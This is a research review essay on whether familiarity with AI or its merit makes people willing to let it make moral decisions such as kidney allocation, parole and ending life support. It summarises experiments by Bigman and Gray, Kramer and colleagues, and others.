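# Does familiarity or merit make people willing to hand moral decisions to AI?

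## What would it mean for familiarity, and not merit, to drive delegation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or help make decisions about who receives a donated kidney, who gets a loan and who stays in jail before trial. In surveys and experiments, people's willingness to have machines in these roles varies with the decision and with how the question is asked. The reasons for their answers are harder to find out. People may hand a decision to a machine because it decides well, or because machines already make decisions of that kind and the idea no longer seems strange.

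Many patients who need a kidney transplant have a spouse or relative who is willing to donate but is a poor match. A kidney exchange programme enters these pairs in a database and searches for swaps, in which the donor from one pair gives to the patient in another, sometimes through a chain of three or more pairs. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) describes how the search software balances up to a dozen priorities, including the patients' ages, how long they have waited and how rare a compatible donor is for each of them, rather than simply maximising the number of transplants. This balance affects which patients get a kidney and which stay on the list.

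Suppose a hospital must choose whether a committee of doctors or this kind of software will select the patients for each round of an exchange, and a survey shows that its patients prefer the software. If they prefer it because it finds more matches and ranks people fairly, the survey gives the hospital some evidence that the software is good. But if they prefer it because they have read that other hospitals use it, they would just as readily accept a worse program that had been in the news.

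Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, gave online participants 18 scenarios, including kidney exchange and criminal sentencing, and asked whether humans or computers should decide. People tended to favour computers for the kinds of decision they had already heard of computers making. The researchers suggested that as computers visibly take on more important roles, "this might in itself generate acceptance". But in the same surveys, people who thought computers were good at complicated tasks also tended to favour them. The data are therefore consistent with both familiarity and merit as explanations, and distinguishing the two requires careful definitions.

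### Moral decisions and who makes them

A moral decision is one that distributes serious benefit or harm among people, or one on which people hold moral views about the right choice. This definition covers two kinds of software. Bonnefon and colleagues call a program that looks for skin cancer an implicit moral machine, because it doesn't have to resolve dilemmas but its mistakes hurt patients. Kidney-matching software is an explicit moral machine, because it is designed to weigh one patient's claim against another's. People mostly need to know how many mistakes the cancer program makes and who suffers them, but for the kidney software they also need to know whose values set the priorities.

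Enforcing a moral rule differs from making a moral decision, and people react to it differently. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied what they call moral compliance, which means upholding rules that somebody else has already set, as when a clothing firm checks its suppliers for forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI above humans in that role because they saw no ulterior motives in it. The two tasks can be hard to tell apart. If a committee of doctors has fixed how much age counts against waiting time, the matching software only applies the committee's rule. If the software's developers chose the weights, the moral decision is built into the program, and results about compliance are little evidence of whether patients would accept it.

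Studies also differ in what they ask people to do, and four measures often pass under the one word "acceptance".

Approval of other people's use of AI is the easiest measure to collect, but respondents face no consequences for their ratings. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 US adults rate a selection from 100 uses of AI on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons received the lowest rating, 1.31.

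Preferring an AI decision-maker for oneself is more personal than approving of one. Many patients would rather see a human doctor because they expect an AI to miss whatever is unusual about them. The same person can approve of an AI without wanting it for themselves. People trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, according to a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Kramer and colleagues asked who "should" decide, which falls somewhere between approval and personal preference because the question didn't specify whose kidney was at stake.

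Advice-taking is a behaviour that researchers can observe. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people feedback from a fake AI on their judgments about allocating donor kidneys and looked for changes in those judgments. When a judgment is a number, researchers can compute the weight a person gives to advice by dividing how far the person moves from their first guess by the distance between that guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 140, hears 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

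Delegation means letting the AI system make the decision. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes it as a transfer of decision authority, but includes accepting an answer that the AI proposes. That is broader than what delegation means in the kidney case, where the hospital is taking advice if a doctor reads the software's list and can redo it, but has delegated if the list goes out as it stands.

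A patient at that hospital may never have agreed to this, or even know about it. This is one reason Everett and colleagues warn policymakers not to take the use of AI as a sign that the public accepts it.

### What familiarity and merit consist of

Familiarity is how much a person has heard of, seen or used AI for a kind of decision. Exposure is an event that produces familiarity, such as reading an article or trying the software. A person can be familiar with AI in at least four ways. In kidney exchange, for example, one person has heard that software could match donors with patients, and another knows that exchanges already use it. A transplant coordinator uses the software every week without knowing how it ranks patients, and a computer scientist who has never been in a transplant ward may understand the ranking fully.

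Four kinds of familiarity carry different amounts of information about the quality of AI software. Hearing of a possible use gives a person almost no information. Knowing that hospitals use the software suggests that somebody judged it good enough. Using it shows a person some of its results, and understanding it lets a person judge the method. A study that combines all four can't show which one affected people's willingness to delegate.

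Many studies don't separate hearing about a use of AI from having experience with it. Kramer and colleagues asked how much participants had "heard about, or had experience with" computers doing a task, which groups people who had only read about it with people who had worked with it. Eriksson and colleagues asked separately about direct experience of a use and about whether people or organisations in the country do it. One of the questionnaires that Everett and colleagues list scores having used similar systems separately from understanding why the system did what it did.

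Merit is how good a system's decisions are, both in their outcomes and in how the system reaches them. Its measurable part is reliability, which is how often the system reaches the right outcome compared with the human alternative. People can misjudge the humans in that comparison as easily as the machine. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which people estimated that human experts get 20 to 30% of their predictions of loan default or reoffending wrong, which is probably too low. The same people wanted a machine's error rate to stay under 10%. A program with a 15% error rate would therefore fall short of their standard, even though it would make fewer errors than they thought experts make.

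People care about more than reliability. COMPAS is software that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS made mistakes at similar rates for white and black defendants. But it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would be re-arrested, and more often wrongly predicted that white defendants would not be. An overall error rate doesn't show this difference. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly disapprove of them, largely because they regard the weapons as less moral.

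Psychologists now measure performance trust, or whether people think a system is able and dependable, separately from moral trust, or whether they think it is ethical and sincere. Everett and colleagues point out that a system can be reliable but unethical, or well-meaning in design but unreliable. People may therefore prefer a human on a kidney panel because of their views about fairness, and showing that the software produces more transplants won't necessarily change that preference.

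### From a good system to a decision to use it

Even a system with great merit changes nobody's mind directly. People have to form a belief about it first. Everett and colleagues lay out the steps between a system's qualities and a person's behaviour, and their terms recur throughout the research:

- Actual trustworthiness consists of the objective characteristics that make a system worth trusting.
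- Perceived trustworthiness is a person's impression of those characteristics.
- Trust, as an attitude, is a willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain.
- Trusting behaviour is what the person then does, such as following the system's advice or delegating to it.

Merit corresponds roughly to actual trustworthiness. Perceived merit (how good a person believes the system's decisions are) corresponds to perceived trustworthiness. In the standard model, each step leads to the next, but any link can fail. Engineers can make a system safer without anyone noticing. Making a system's workings easier to inspect should help people trust it, but the evidence is mixed. Some people say they trust an AI but never use it, perhaps because the stakes frighten them, and others follow a system they call untrustworthy.

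People form impressions of an AI's character and act on them. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting a machine, because real trust requires a partner who can show good will, and we can only rely on a machine, as we rely on a chair. They may be right about machines, but that matters less for explaining why people delegate.

### Aversion, appreciation and calibration

Two labels for people's reactions to algorithms come from studies of forecasting, a very different task from organ allocation. One is algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants predicted, for example, how well business students would do, then chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human (usually themselves). The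 model forecast better in all five studies, but participants who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore errors, chose it less often than those who had not.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to prefer an algorithm to a human or give its advice more weight. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, and only its stated source differed. People gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest because, as Logg and colleagues noticed, Dietvorst's participants also mostly chose the model when they had not seen it perform.

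Ideally, delegation would be calibrated, with people delegating more where the system is more reliable than the human alternative and less where it isn't, so neither tendency is a virtue in itself. If the kidney software beat the doctors on ordinary cases but did worse on children's cases, a well-calibrated hospital would give it the ordinary cases and leave the children's cases to the committee.

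The idea of calibration comes from research on industrial automation, where it meant a match between an operator's trust and the machine's capabilities. Later work often applies it to single pieces of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system gets good results but shows no discernment. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, therefore calls for measuring both how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

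Both measurements require knowing the right answers, which seriously limits their use for moral decisions. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration suits problems whose options, goals and possible outcomes people know in advance. They imagine a hiker who follows correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter on it when a storm comes, and gets hurt. Judging the advice only by its accuracy would miss the hiker's need for shelter. In kidney exchange, a hospital can count transplants and failed grafts, but no data will show whether a younger patient should go ahead of one who has waited longer. People can therefore calibrate their delegation to the software's reliability, but not to the justice of its priorities.

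### What each hypothesis predicts

These terms make the opening question testable, at least in principle. If familiarity drives acceptance, acceptance should rise with exposure even when the system's reliability stays the same. For example, if two hospitals use identical software but only one has had press coverage, acceptance should be higher at that hospital. If merit drives acceptance, then between two hospitals with equal coverage, acceptance should be higher at the one with the more reliable software.

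| What drives acceptance | More exposure, same reliability | More reliability, same exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity alone | Acceptance rises | No change |
| Merit alone | No change | Acceptance rises |
| Both, separately | Acceptance rises | Acceptance rises |
| Perceived merit, which exposure can alter | Acceptance follows people's changed opinion of the system, up or down | Acceptance rises if people notice the improvement |

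Both hypotheses can be true at once. The last row probably deserves the most attention, because exposure often gives people information about quality too. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was equally reliable for everyone and only exposure to its forecasts varied, yet exposure lowered acceptance. Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better, but as a group they were still among the least likely to choose it. Lower confidence in the model accounted for part of the drop. This result contradicts a simple rule that exposure increases acceptance, although watching a system err is very different from reading that hospitals use it.

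Exposure can also make people more favourable to AI by improving their view of its merit. For the average use of AI in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, people with more experience of that use found it more acceptable, and their views of its risks, benefits and other moral qualities accounted for about 44% of the link. The remaining 56% probably includes beliefs about the system's quality that the survey's five tick-boxes didn't capture. Some of it may also be what psychologists call mere exposure, a liking that grows from contact alone.

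The distinction matters to the hospital even if every patient sincerely says "I chose the software because it is good". Press coverage might have produced that belief without any change in the software. Perceived merit would then be the immediate cause of their choice, but actual merit would not have affected it.

Trends over time can't show whether familiarity or merit drives delegation, because AI systems have become more common and more capable together. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years. Either hypothesis predicts that decline. In surveys taken at a single moment, acceptance may produce experience as well as the reverse, because people who already approve of a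 use are more likely to take it up. Assigning exposure at random removes this second problem, but it isolates familiarity only if participants draw no conclusions from the exposure about how well the system works.

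## When do people want a human, and when an AI, to make a moral decision?

Familiarity and merit can only shift preferences people already have. In most experiments, most people initially want a human to make life-and-death decisions.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most, each person read about one decision-maker, either a human or a machine. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it was for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether they would forbid it from deciding. The permissibility score is the average of the three answers, with the last one reversed.

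| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving decisions that could kill | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

By convention, a gap of 0.8 or more is large. In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine, but it has a 5% chance of killing him and can't wait until someone reaches his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants scored HealthComp lower than the doctor whether the child died or recovered.

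The same thing happened in a drone study that varied the outcome within one experiment. The missile either missed a terrorist and killed four children, or killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few civilians. The better outcome raised the scores of both the human officer and the computer, but it didn't detectably narrow the gap between them. People therefore object to the machine even when they know things turned out well. They may still expect it to do worse over many cases, since one successful operation is weak evidence of how it will perform in others.

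Some of the scenarios were worded in the human's favor. In the first drone study and the surgery study in which the child died, the text described the human as compassionate and the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". This wording can't explain the whole effect, because the drone figures in the table come from a repeat without those descriptions, and the study in which the child recovered also left them out.

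### What people think a machine lacks

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to how people perceive minds. Psychologists divide a perceived mind into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. Participants in the parole study rated a supercomputer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and a parole committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience. When the researchers took such ratings into account, the gap in permissibility shrank in the parole study and was no longer significant in the surgery studies.

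This is suggestive, but the same people rated the machine's mind and its right to decide in one sitting, so anyone who disliked the machine could have marked it down on both. A further experiment gives better evidence that perceived mind affects judgments of humans. Participants thought it more permissible for a human colonel to order a drone strike when he was described as having more capacity to think or to feel. To test the effect for machines, the researchers gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions. Its rating for experience, the capacity to feel, rose from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but its permissibility rating rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Perhaps people find a machine that talks about its feelings unnerving, as the researchers suggest. The test may also have been too weak, because even the emotional version was rated low for experience.

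Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) offer a different explanation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They propose that people expect an algorithm to maximise, picking whatever produces the most of some measured outcome and ignoring everything else. Many people think this is the wrong way to make a moral choice, because they want the decision-maker to respect rules such as "do no harm" and to consider what is special about a case. For example, kidney-matching software that only maximised transplants would drop a patient who had waited ten years if that allowed one more transplant.

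Their first study asked 707 people about seven decisions at a health insurance company, and in all seven people expected an algorithm to maximise more than a human employee would. In the second study, participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to leave an insurer that switched from an employee to an algorithm. The average was 1.81 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements and 3.38 if it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine. The more a decision touched on people's moral convictions, the more likely they said they were to leave. This comparison fills a gap in earlier work by Bigman and Gray, who tested only moral decisions and so couldn't show that morality was the reason for the aversion.

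In the most direct test of the account, about 1,600 people read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines an insurer covered. Half of them also read that the insurer would train this decision-maker to maximise measurable outcomes. Reading about the training raised people's intention to leave the insurer from 2.10 to 2.66 for the employee, but only from 2.91 to 3.08 for the algorithm, presumably because they already assumed that it maximised. The gap between human and algorithm fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so maximising might account for about half of the stronger objection to the algorithm in this case. This may be an overestimate, because an insurer that promises to weigh "measurable costs and benefits" could sound as if it plans to save money on medicine, which people would dislike for other reasons.

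### Ending life support

In both accounts, people are averse to machines making a certain kind of decision. The largest recent set of experiments found that this aversion also depends on what the machine decides. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in English, Czech and Finnish. Most are set in 2051, when either a human or a robot doctor decides whether to turn off life support for a man who has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up.

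When the doctor turned it off, English-speaking participants approved of the human's decision more than the robot's, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale. When the doctor kept it on, they approved of both equally. Czech participants showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points for turning it off.

Laakasuo and colleagues argue that this counts against the perceived-mind account, because if people object to machines for lacking minds, a robot should lose approval whichever way it decides. But Bigman and Gray mostly asked whether the machine should be deciding at all, whereas the life-support experiments asked whether the decision was right. Someone can think that a robot shouldn't make the decision and still be glad that it kept the patient alive. Turning off life support is also irreversible, while keeping the patient alive is not. That may be part of the reason for the difference,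 though none of the experiments tested it.

The fourth study only partly supports the idea that people stop preferring a human doctor when a robot would be carrying out a conscious patient's wish to die. People still approved more of the human in three of the four ways of letting or helping such a patient die. The exception was withdrawing a respirator, where the human's lead was 0.29 points and not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from −0.11 to 0.70, so the gap could still be as large as the one in the Czech experiment.

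The experiments give mixed support to a compromise in which an AI advises and a human decides. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three options for the spinal surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone. In the life-support experiments, however, people approved less of turning off the machine if the recommendation came from an AI rather than a senior physician, even when a human doctor reviewed it and made the final decision. People may welcome AI advice that adds to a doctor's judgment, as in the surgery study, but object when it replaces another human's advice, as in the life-support experiments.

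The researchers registered their plans in advance, but none of their hypotheses held consistently, and they describe all the studies in the series as exploratory. The lower approval for a robot that turns off life support is well replicated across their samples, but it is much less certain which conditions remove the difference in approval.

### How far merit moves people

Bigman and Gray tested in two ways whether people want the machine more when they learn that it decides better, and the results differed.

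In the first version, 201 people chose whether the doctor or HealthComp should make the surgery decision. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. This is a very large effect (a correlation of 0.67 between HealthComp's advantage and people's choice), far larger than the effect of the emotional voice. The other 28% still preferred the doctor, whose decisions go wrong five times as often.

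In the second version, each participant rated only one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. All participants read that doctors average 75%, so they could have compared the decision-maker with the average doctor themselves. The success rate had no detectable effect on the ratings. HealthComp averaged 2.49 and the doctor 2.94. Even a HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored slightly below a doctor with 75%, although that difference fell just short of significance.

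The researchers explain the contrast by arguing that a figure such as 95% is hard to judge alone but easy to judge next to a worse one. The two versions may also have measured different things. A choice makes people weigh the machine's better results against their discomfort, whereas a question about what is appropriate lets them answer on principle. If a hospital surveys its patients about kidney-matching software, the wording could decide the result. Patients asked only whether the software is acceptable may seem indifferent to how well it works, but the same patients might choose it by a wide margin if the form listed both success rates.

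The later medical experiments fit this pattern, since they also asked for ratings rather than choices. In one, Laakasuo and colleagues gave 1,097 people an AI doctor whose past predictions had been between 77% and 97% correct. Each extra percentage point raised approval of its decision to end life support by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.4 points across the whole range. Approval was 0.21 points higher when the AI could explain its method. Another experiment described the doctor either as highly competent or as constantly making mistakes. People approved equally of a competent robot and a competent human who turned off life support, which suggests that doubts about competence explain part of the usual gap. But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping life support on, where the earlier experiments had found none.

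Participants in these studies answered for free or for a flat fee, so they lost no money by preferring the human. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business and to choose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and human experts with a 60% chance. A success paid €4, so choosing the experts cost a student 40 cents on average. The odds were the same for everyone, and only the service the business offered differed.

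In the three serious cases (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal files), 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% in the three trivial ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought students would think harder about serious matters and therefore follow the better odds. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, they will turn down the better system most often where its advantage would save the most lives. The study is small, with at most 25 students per service, and nobody's scan or trial depended on the answers. But it shows that many people will give up some money to avoid an algorithm they know to be better.

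The size of the advantage probably matters too. For medical decisions, 7% of people chose the machine when it had no advantage, 54% when its advantage was ten percentage points and 72% when it was twenty. The 54% figure comes from only 24 German students and the others from North Americans in a different scenario, so this is only weak evidence of a trend.

Filiz and colleagues also tested whether familiarity made a difference. Students chose the algorithm 63% of the time for the everyday tasks of driving, choosing recipes and checking the weather, and 59% of the time for the three less familiar tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this compared familiarity with the task, not with AI doing it. Most people have driven a car but never been in one that drives itself. The result is therefore little evidence against the idea that hearing about AI in a role makes people accept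 it there. Bigman and Gray thought that idea plausible, and suggested that people in Japan might accept machines' moral decisions more readily because robots are more familiar to them, but they didn't test it.

### Where people choose the AI

When lives are not at stake, the preference for humans weakens and sometimes reverses. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports that survey respondents chose an algorithm over a human for common consumer decisions 52.2% of the time. Both it and *Worse Than Human?* (2022), the law-journal article behind the survey, report that these choices depended on cost, speed and accuracy. Many such decisions have little moral content, so a near-even split is compatible with a strong aversion to algorithms elsewhere.

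A decision about fairness provides a clearer exception. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had participants in an online experiment earn money through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (an intelligence-test puzzle). They then paired the participants and asked each one who should redistribute the pair's earnings, an uninvolved person or an algorithm trained on earlier participants' decisions. More than 64% chose the algorithm, even though there is no correct way to divide the money. One person may think that everyone should get the same, and another that people should keep what they earned through effort.

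The stakes are the most obvious of several possible reasons why these people wanted an algorithm and Bigman and Gray's participants did not. A few euros were at stake in one case and a child's life in the other. Filiz and colleagues' results also suggest that the stakes matter. But whether people see a decision as moral may matter more than how much is at stake. In one of their studies, Dietvorst and Bartels told people that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate and asked which should make six kinds of allocation, from handing out coupons to rescuing people from a flood. People who felt that a decision involved their moral convictions tended to prefer the human. The perceived importance of the decision had no detectable effect once the analysis controlled for those convictions and the type of decision.

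People's preference also depends on how much discretion the decision-maker has. Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that could raise its profits by tolerating forced labour. Half were told that the company had adopted outside standards and needed somebody to apply them, and half that it needed somebody to decide what its standards should be. Participants then used a slider from 0 (a human) to 100 (an AI) to show which would lead to more ethical outcomes. The average was 46.89 for enforcing rules and 34.47 for making them.

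Taking away the AI's discretion therefore removed most of its disadvantage, but people still preferred the human on average, since both averages are on the human side of 50. In the team's four earlier studies, where each person read about only one of the two, the AI enforcer did better. For instance, people were a little more willing to buy shoes from a company that used one (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). So here too the result depends on whether people compare the two candidates directly, but this time the comparison hurt the AI. Comparison drew attention to the machine's strength when people saw success rates side by side, but without those figures it may have reminded them of what they value in a human.

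Participants' reasons also differed between the two roles. When the job was to enforce rules, 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% when the job was to make them. Participants mentioned the need for human feeling or judgment in 33% of answers about enforcing rules and 52% of answers about making them.

This makes suspicion of humans a plausible reason to prefer an AI, but the direct tests are inconclusive. In a study set in a bank, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people suspected a human enforcer of ulterior motives more than an AI (4.36 against 3.02 out of 7) and rated the bank lower as a result. They then tried to remove the AI's advantage by telling people that the enforcer, whether human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics. The advantage didn't shrink, but this doesn't rule out suspicion as the explanation, because people still suspected the human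 more than the AI after reading the same accusation.

Chugunova and Luhan also tested the effect of suspicion. In some versions of their experiment, the human could learn which painting each participant preferred, and so could favour people with similar taste. Participants were no more likely to choose the algorithm in those versions. The two projects' results may differ because Nyilasy's participants had more reason to be suspicious. Most of Nyilasy's scenarios described an executive whose bonus depended on the company's profits. Such a person is more worrying than a stranger with no money at stake who might share your taste in art.

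People can be willing to let AI make decisions that affect them, at least when the sums are small. In the redistribution experiment, participants chose an algorithm to decide about their own money, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants were judging what happened to strangers. The two studies also differ in stakes and subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a person's role. Filiz and colleagues cite an experiment by Utz, Wolfers and Göritz that varied the role while keeping the scenario the same. Whether participants imagined making the decision or being affected by it significantly changed their choice in only one of three scenarios, the allocation of ventilators to Covid-19 patients.

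Choosing an algorithm also doesn't guarantee that people will like its decisions. Chugunova and Luhan found that participants were slightly more satisfied with redistributions made by a human, even when the algorithm would have divided the money in the same way. Participants tolerated principles of fairness they didn't share, but were most annoyed by divisions that followed no recognisable principle. Following a recognisable principle is a kind of merit that success rates don't measure.

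### How old the evidence is

Much of this evidence predates the language models that people now use. Bigman and Gray published in 2018, Filiz and colleagues collected their data in November 2020, and Dietvorst and Bartels submitted their article a month later. Chugunova and Luhan's article appeared in 2024, but the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition had announced the main findings in *Ruled by Robots* (2022), before ChatGPT came out. The participants in these studies pictured an "autonomous statistics-based computer system", or something like it, and few of them could have had a conversation with one.

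The studies from 2025 and 2026 extend the older work with new scenarios rather than repeating its procedures exactly. People still preferred humans to end life support and to set a company's moral standards, as the older results would lead us to expect. But these studies also describe imaginary machines, either a robot doctor in 2051 or a compliance program with a made-up name. A chatbot that discusses duties and exceptions may seem less like a maximiser than HealthComp did, and more like something with a mind. If the explanations above are right, people who picture such a chatbot should object less to its moral decisions, unless they find it as unsettling as the computer with the emotional voice.

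## Does reading about AI in use change who people want to decide?

Bigman and Gray suggested that people might object less to machines they find familiar, but did not test the idea. Kramer and colleagues tested it in the same year by giving people an article about kidney exchange and asking them, before and after they read it, who should run one. The article shifted people's preferences towards computers. A follow-up experiment found that the same news could also shift preferences towards humans, which suggests that news of AI in use does not produce acceptance by itself.

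### Where the familiarity idea came from

The project began with three surveys about the 18 scenarios, with 98, 98 and 100 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for pay. In the sentencing scenario, for example, a country is writing a constitution after a revolution. Participants marked who should make each decision on a scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans", and then who would probably make the best decisions.

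The researchers began to consider familiarity only after the first survey, when they noticed that people leaned towards computers for decisions they had probably heard of computers already making, such as how closely a car follows the one in front or which advertisements a consumer sees. In the next two surveys, they asked people how familiar they were with computers, and with humans, doing each task.

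In 16 of the 18 scenarios in the second survey, people who were more familiar with computers doing a task were also more in favor of computers doing it. This held in only 7 scenarios in the third survey. The two counts may not be comparable, because the paper specifies statistical significance for the 7 but not for the 16. About one scenario in 18 should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so even 7 is more than would usually be expected. The link between familiarity with humans doing a task and a preference for humans was steadier, appearing in 11 scenarios in the second survey and 10 in the third.

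The researchers told some participants at the start that a human could override the computer, and told others that nobody could. Surprisingly, this made no detectable difference in any of the three surveys, even after they added a reminder before every question.

They also gave participants psychological questionnaires on traits including political conservatism, disgust, risk-taking, empathy, impulsiveness and psychopathy. A few links did not replicate. People who cared more about being moral preferred computers in the first survey but not in the second, and people who cared about moral purity preferred computers in the second but not in the third. Kramer and colleagues concluded that preferences depend on previous experience with computers in these roles and not on a person's values. That conclusion is too strong, because a survey of about 100 people has less than an 80% chance of detecting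 a correlation weaker than about 0.28, and many real links between personality and opinion are weaker than that.

The other consistent predictor was how capable people thought computers were. The paper doesn't report whether familiarity still mattered among people who rated computers equally capable. The questionnaire asked both who "should" decide and who would decide best, but the paper doesn't report the two answers separately. If people were also more likely to say computers would decide best in familiar uses, perceived merit could explain much of the link with familiarity.

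### The kidney exchange article

To test whether exposure causes the preference, the researchers had to provide the exposure themselves. They chose kidney exchange because people's survey answers had been near the middle of the scale, few participants knew anything about who runs an exchange, and some exchanges do use computers, so the researchers didn't have to deceive anyone.

The first experiment had 88 participants and the second, an exact repeat, had 89. Participants first said whether they preferred a human or a computer to make the decision in six scenarios: kidney exchange, prescribing medicine, and four others ranging from cases where people strongly wanted a human to cases where they strongly wanted a computer. Then they read an article adapted from material by the National Kidney Registry, an American exchange organisation. It explained how exchanges work, with a diagram of a swap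 among three patient-donor pairs, and mentioned that either computers or humans could direct the process. After a comprehension question, participants gave their preferences on the six scenarios again.

The article came in four versions, which differed only at the end. The first had no added sentence. The second added "Computers are currently being used to make this decision in some exchanges." The third instead added a sentence about people's belief that computers achieve higher success rates than humans. The fourth had both sentences. The researchers expected the article alone to have a small effect, adding either sentence to have a larger one, and adding both to have the largest.

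Across all versions of the article and both experiments, preferences about kidney exchange moved 0.49 points towards computers. But the effects of the versions didn't follow the expected order. The article with sentences about both computers' use and their success had the largest effect, and the article with neither sentence had a larger effect than the articles with only one.

Kramer and colleagues suspected that people who got only one piece of good news noticed that the other was missing. Readers who learn that exchanges use computers, but not how well the computers do, may wonder why the article omits this, while readers who get neither piece of information have no reason to wonder.

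The odd ordering could also be noise. The 177 people were split across four versions, so each version had only about 44 readers. In the first experiment, the shift was statistically significant for the bare article (p = 0.013) and just missed significance for the article about current use (p = 0.053). Those two results are nearly the same, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of whether the versions differed from each other. In the repeat, only the article with both sentences had a significant effect. When the researchers pooled the two experiments, the effect of the sentence about current use was significant (p = 0.022) and the effect of the sentence about success almost was (p = 0.062).

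The bare article may also have contained more information about merit than the researchers assumed when they treated it as pure exposure to the idea that a computer could do the job. A reader who studies a diagram of a three-way swap and pictures the same problem with hundreds of pairs learns that much of the work is searching through combinations, which most people already think computers are good at.

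### When the same news pushed people towards humans

The third experiment, with 154 participants, tested whether readers notice what is missing from the bare article. Everyone gave their preferences, read the article, and then answered hypothetical questions in which they imagined learning from "an authority you trust" that exchanges already use computers, that computers have higher success rates than humans, or both.

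In half the conditions, the researchers told participants what evidence was missing. One group imagined only that exchanges already use computers, while another also read that there was not yet enough data to show whether computers did better than humans. For the question about success, one group also read that evidence of current use was lacking.

Across both groups, news of use and success together had the largest effect, followed by success alone, with current use well behind. The figure for current use combines two opposite shifts. People who only imagined that exchanges use computers moved 0.78 points towards computers, while those who also read that success data were lacking moved 0.29 points towards humans. For the question about success, stating what information was missing made no detectable difference.

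This is the paper's most informative result for deciding between familiarity and merit. Both groups learned that computers already do the job, so if hearing of a use were enough to make people accept it, both should have moved towards computers. But the groups got different information about quality, and this changed the direction of the effect. People were persuaded by evidence of success even when they had no evidence of use, but they stopped being persuaded by use once they knew that nobody had shown success.

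This would mean that a hospital might win patients over by announcing that it uses matching software, but lose their support once a journalist added that nobody had compared the software's results with the doctors'.

The researchers offer two explanations for the reversal. In the first, people who hear that exchanges use computers infer that the computers must work, since otherwise exchanges would have dropped them, and the extra sentence blocks that inference. As Kramer and colleagues note, the 0.78 points would then have been a response to perceived merit from the start. In the second, people weren't thinking about success rates until they read the extra sentence, which made them doubt how well the computers performed. The 0.78 points could then have come from familiarity, which the doubt about merit later overrode. Asking participants how well they thought the computers performed would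 have helped to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such question.

A third possibility is that some participants were reacting to the people who run the exchange, who sound careless if they let software choose patients without knowing whether it works.

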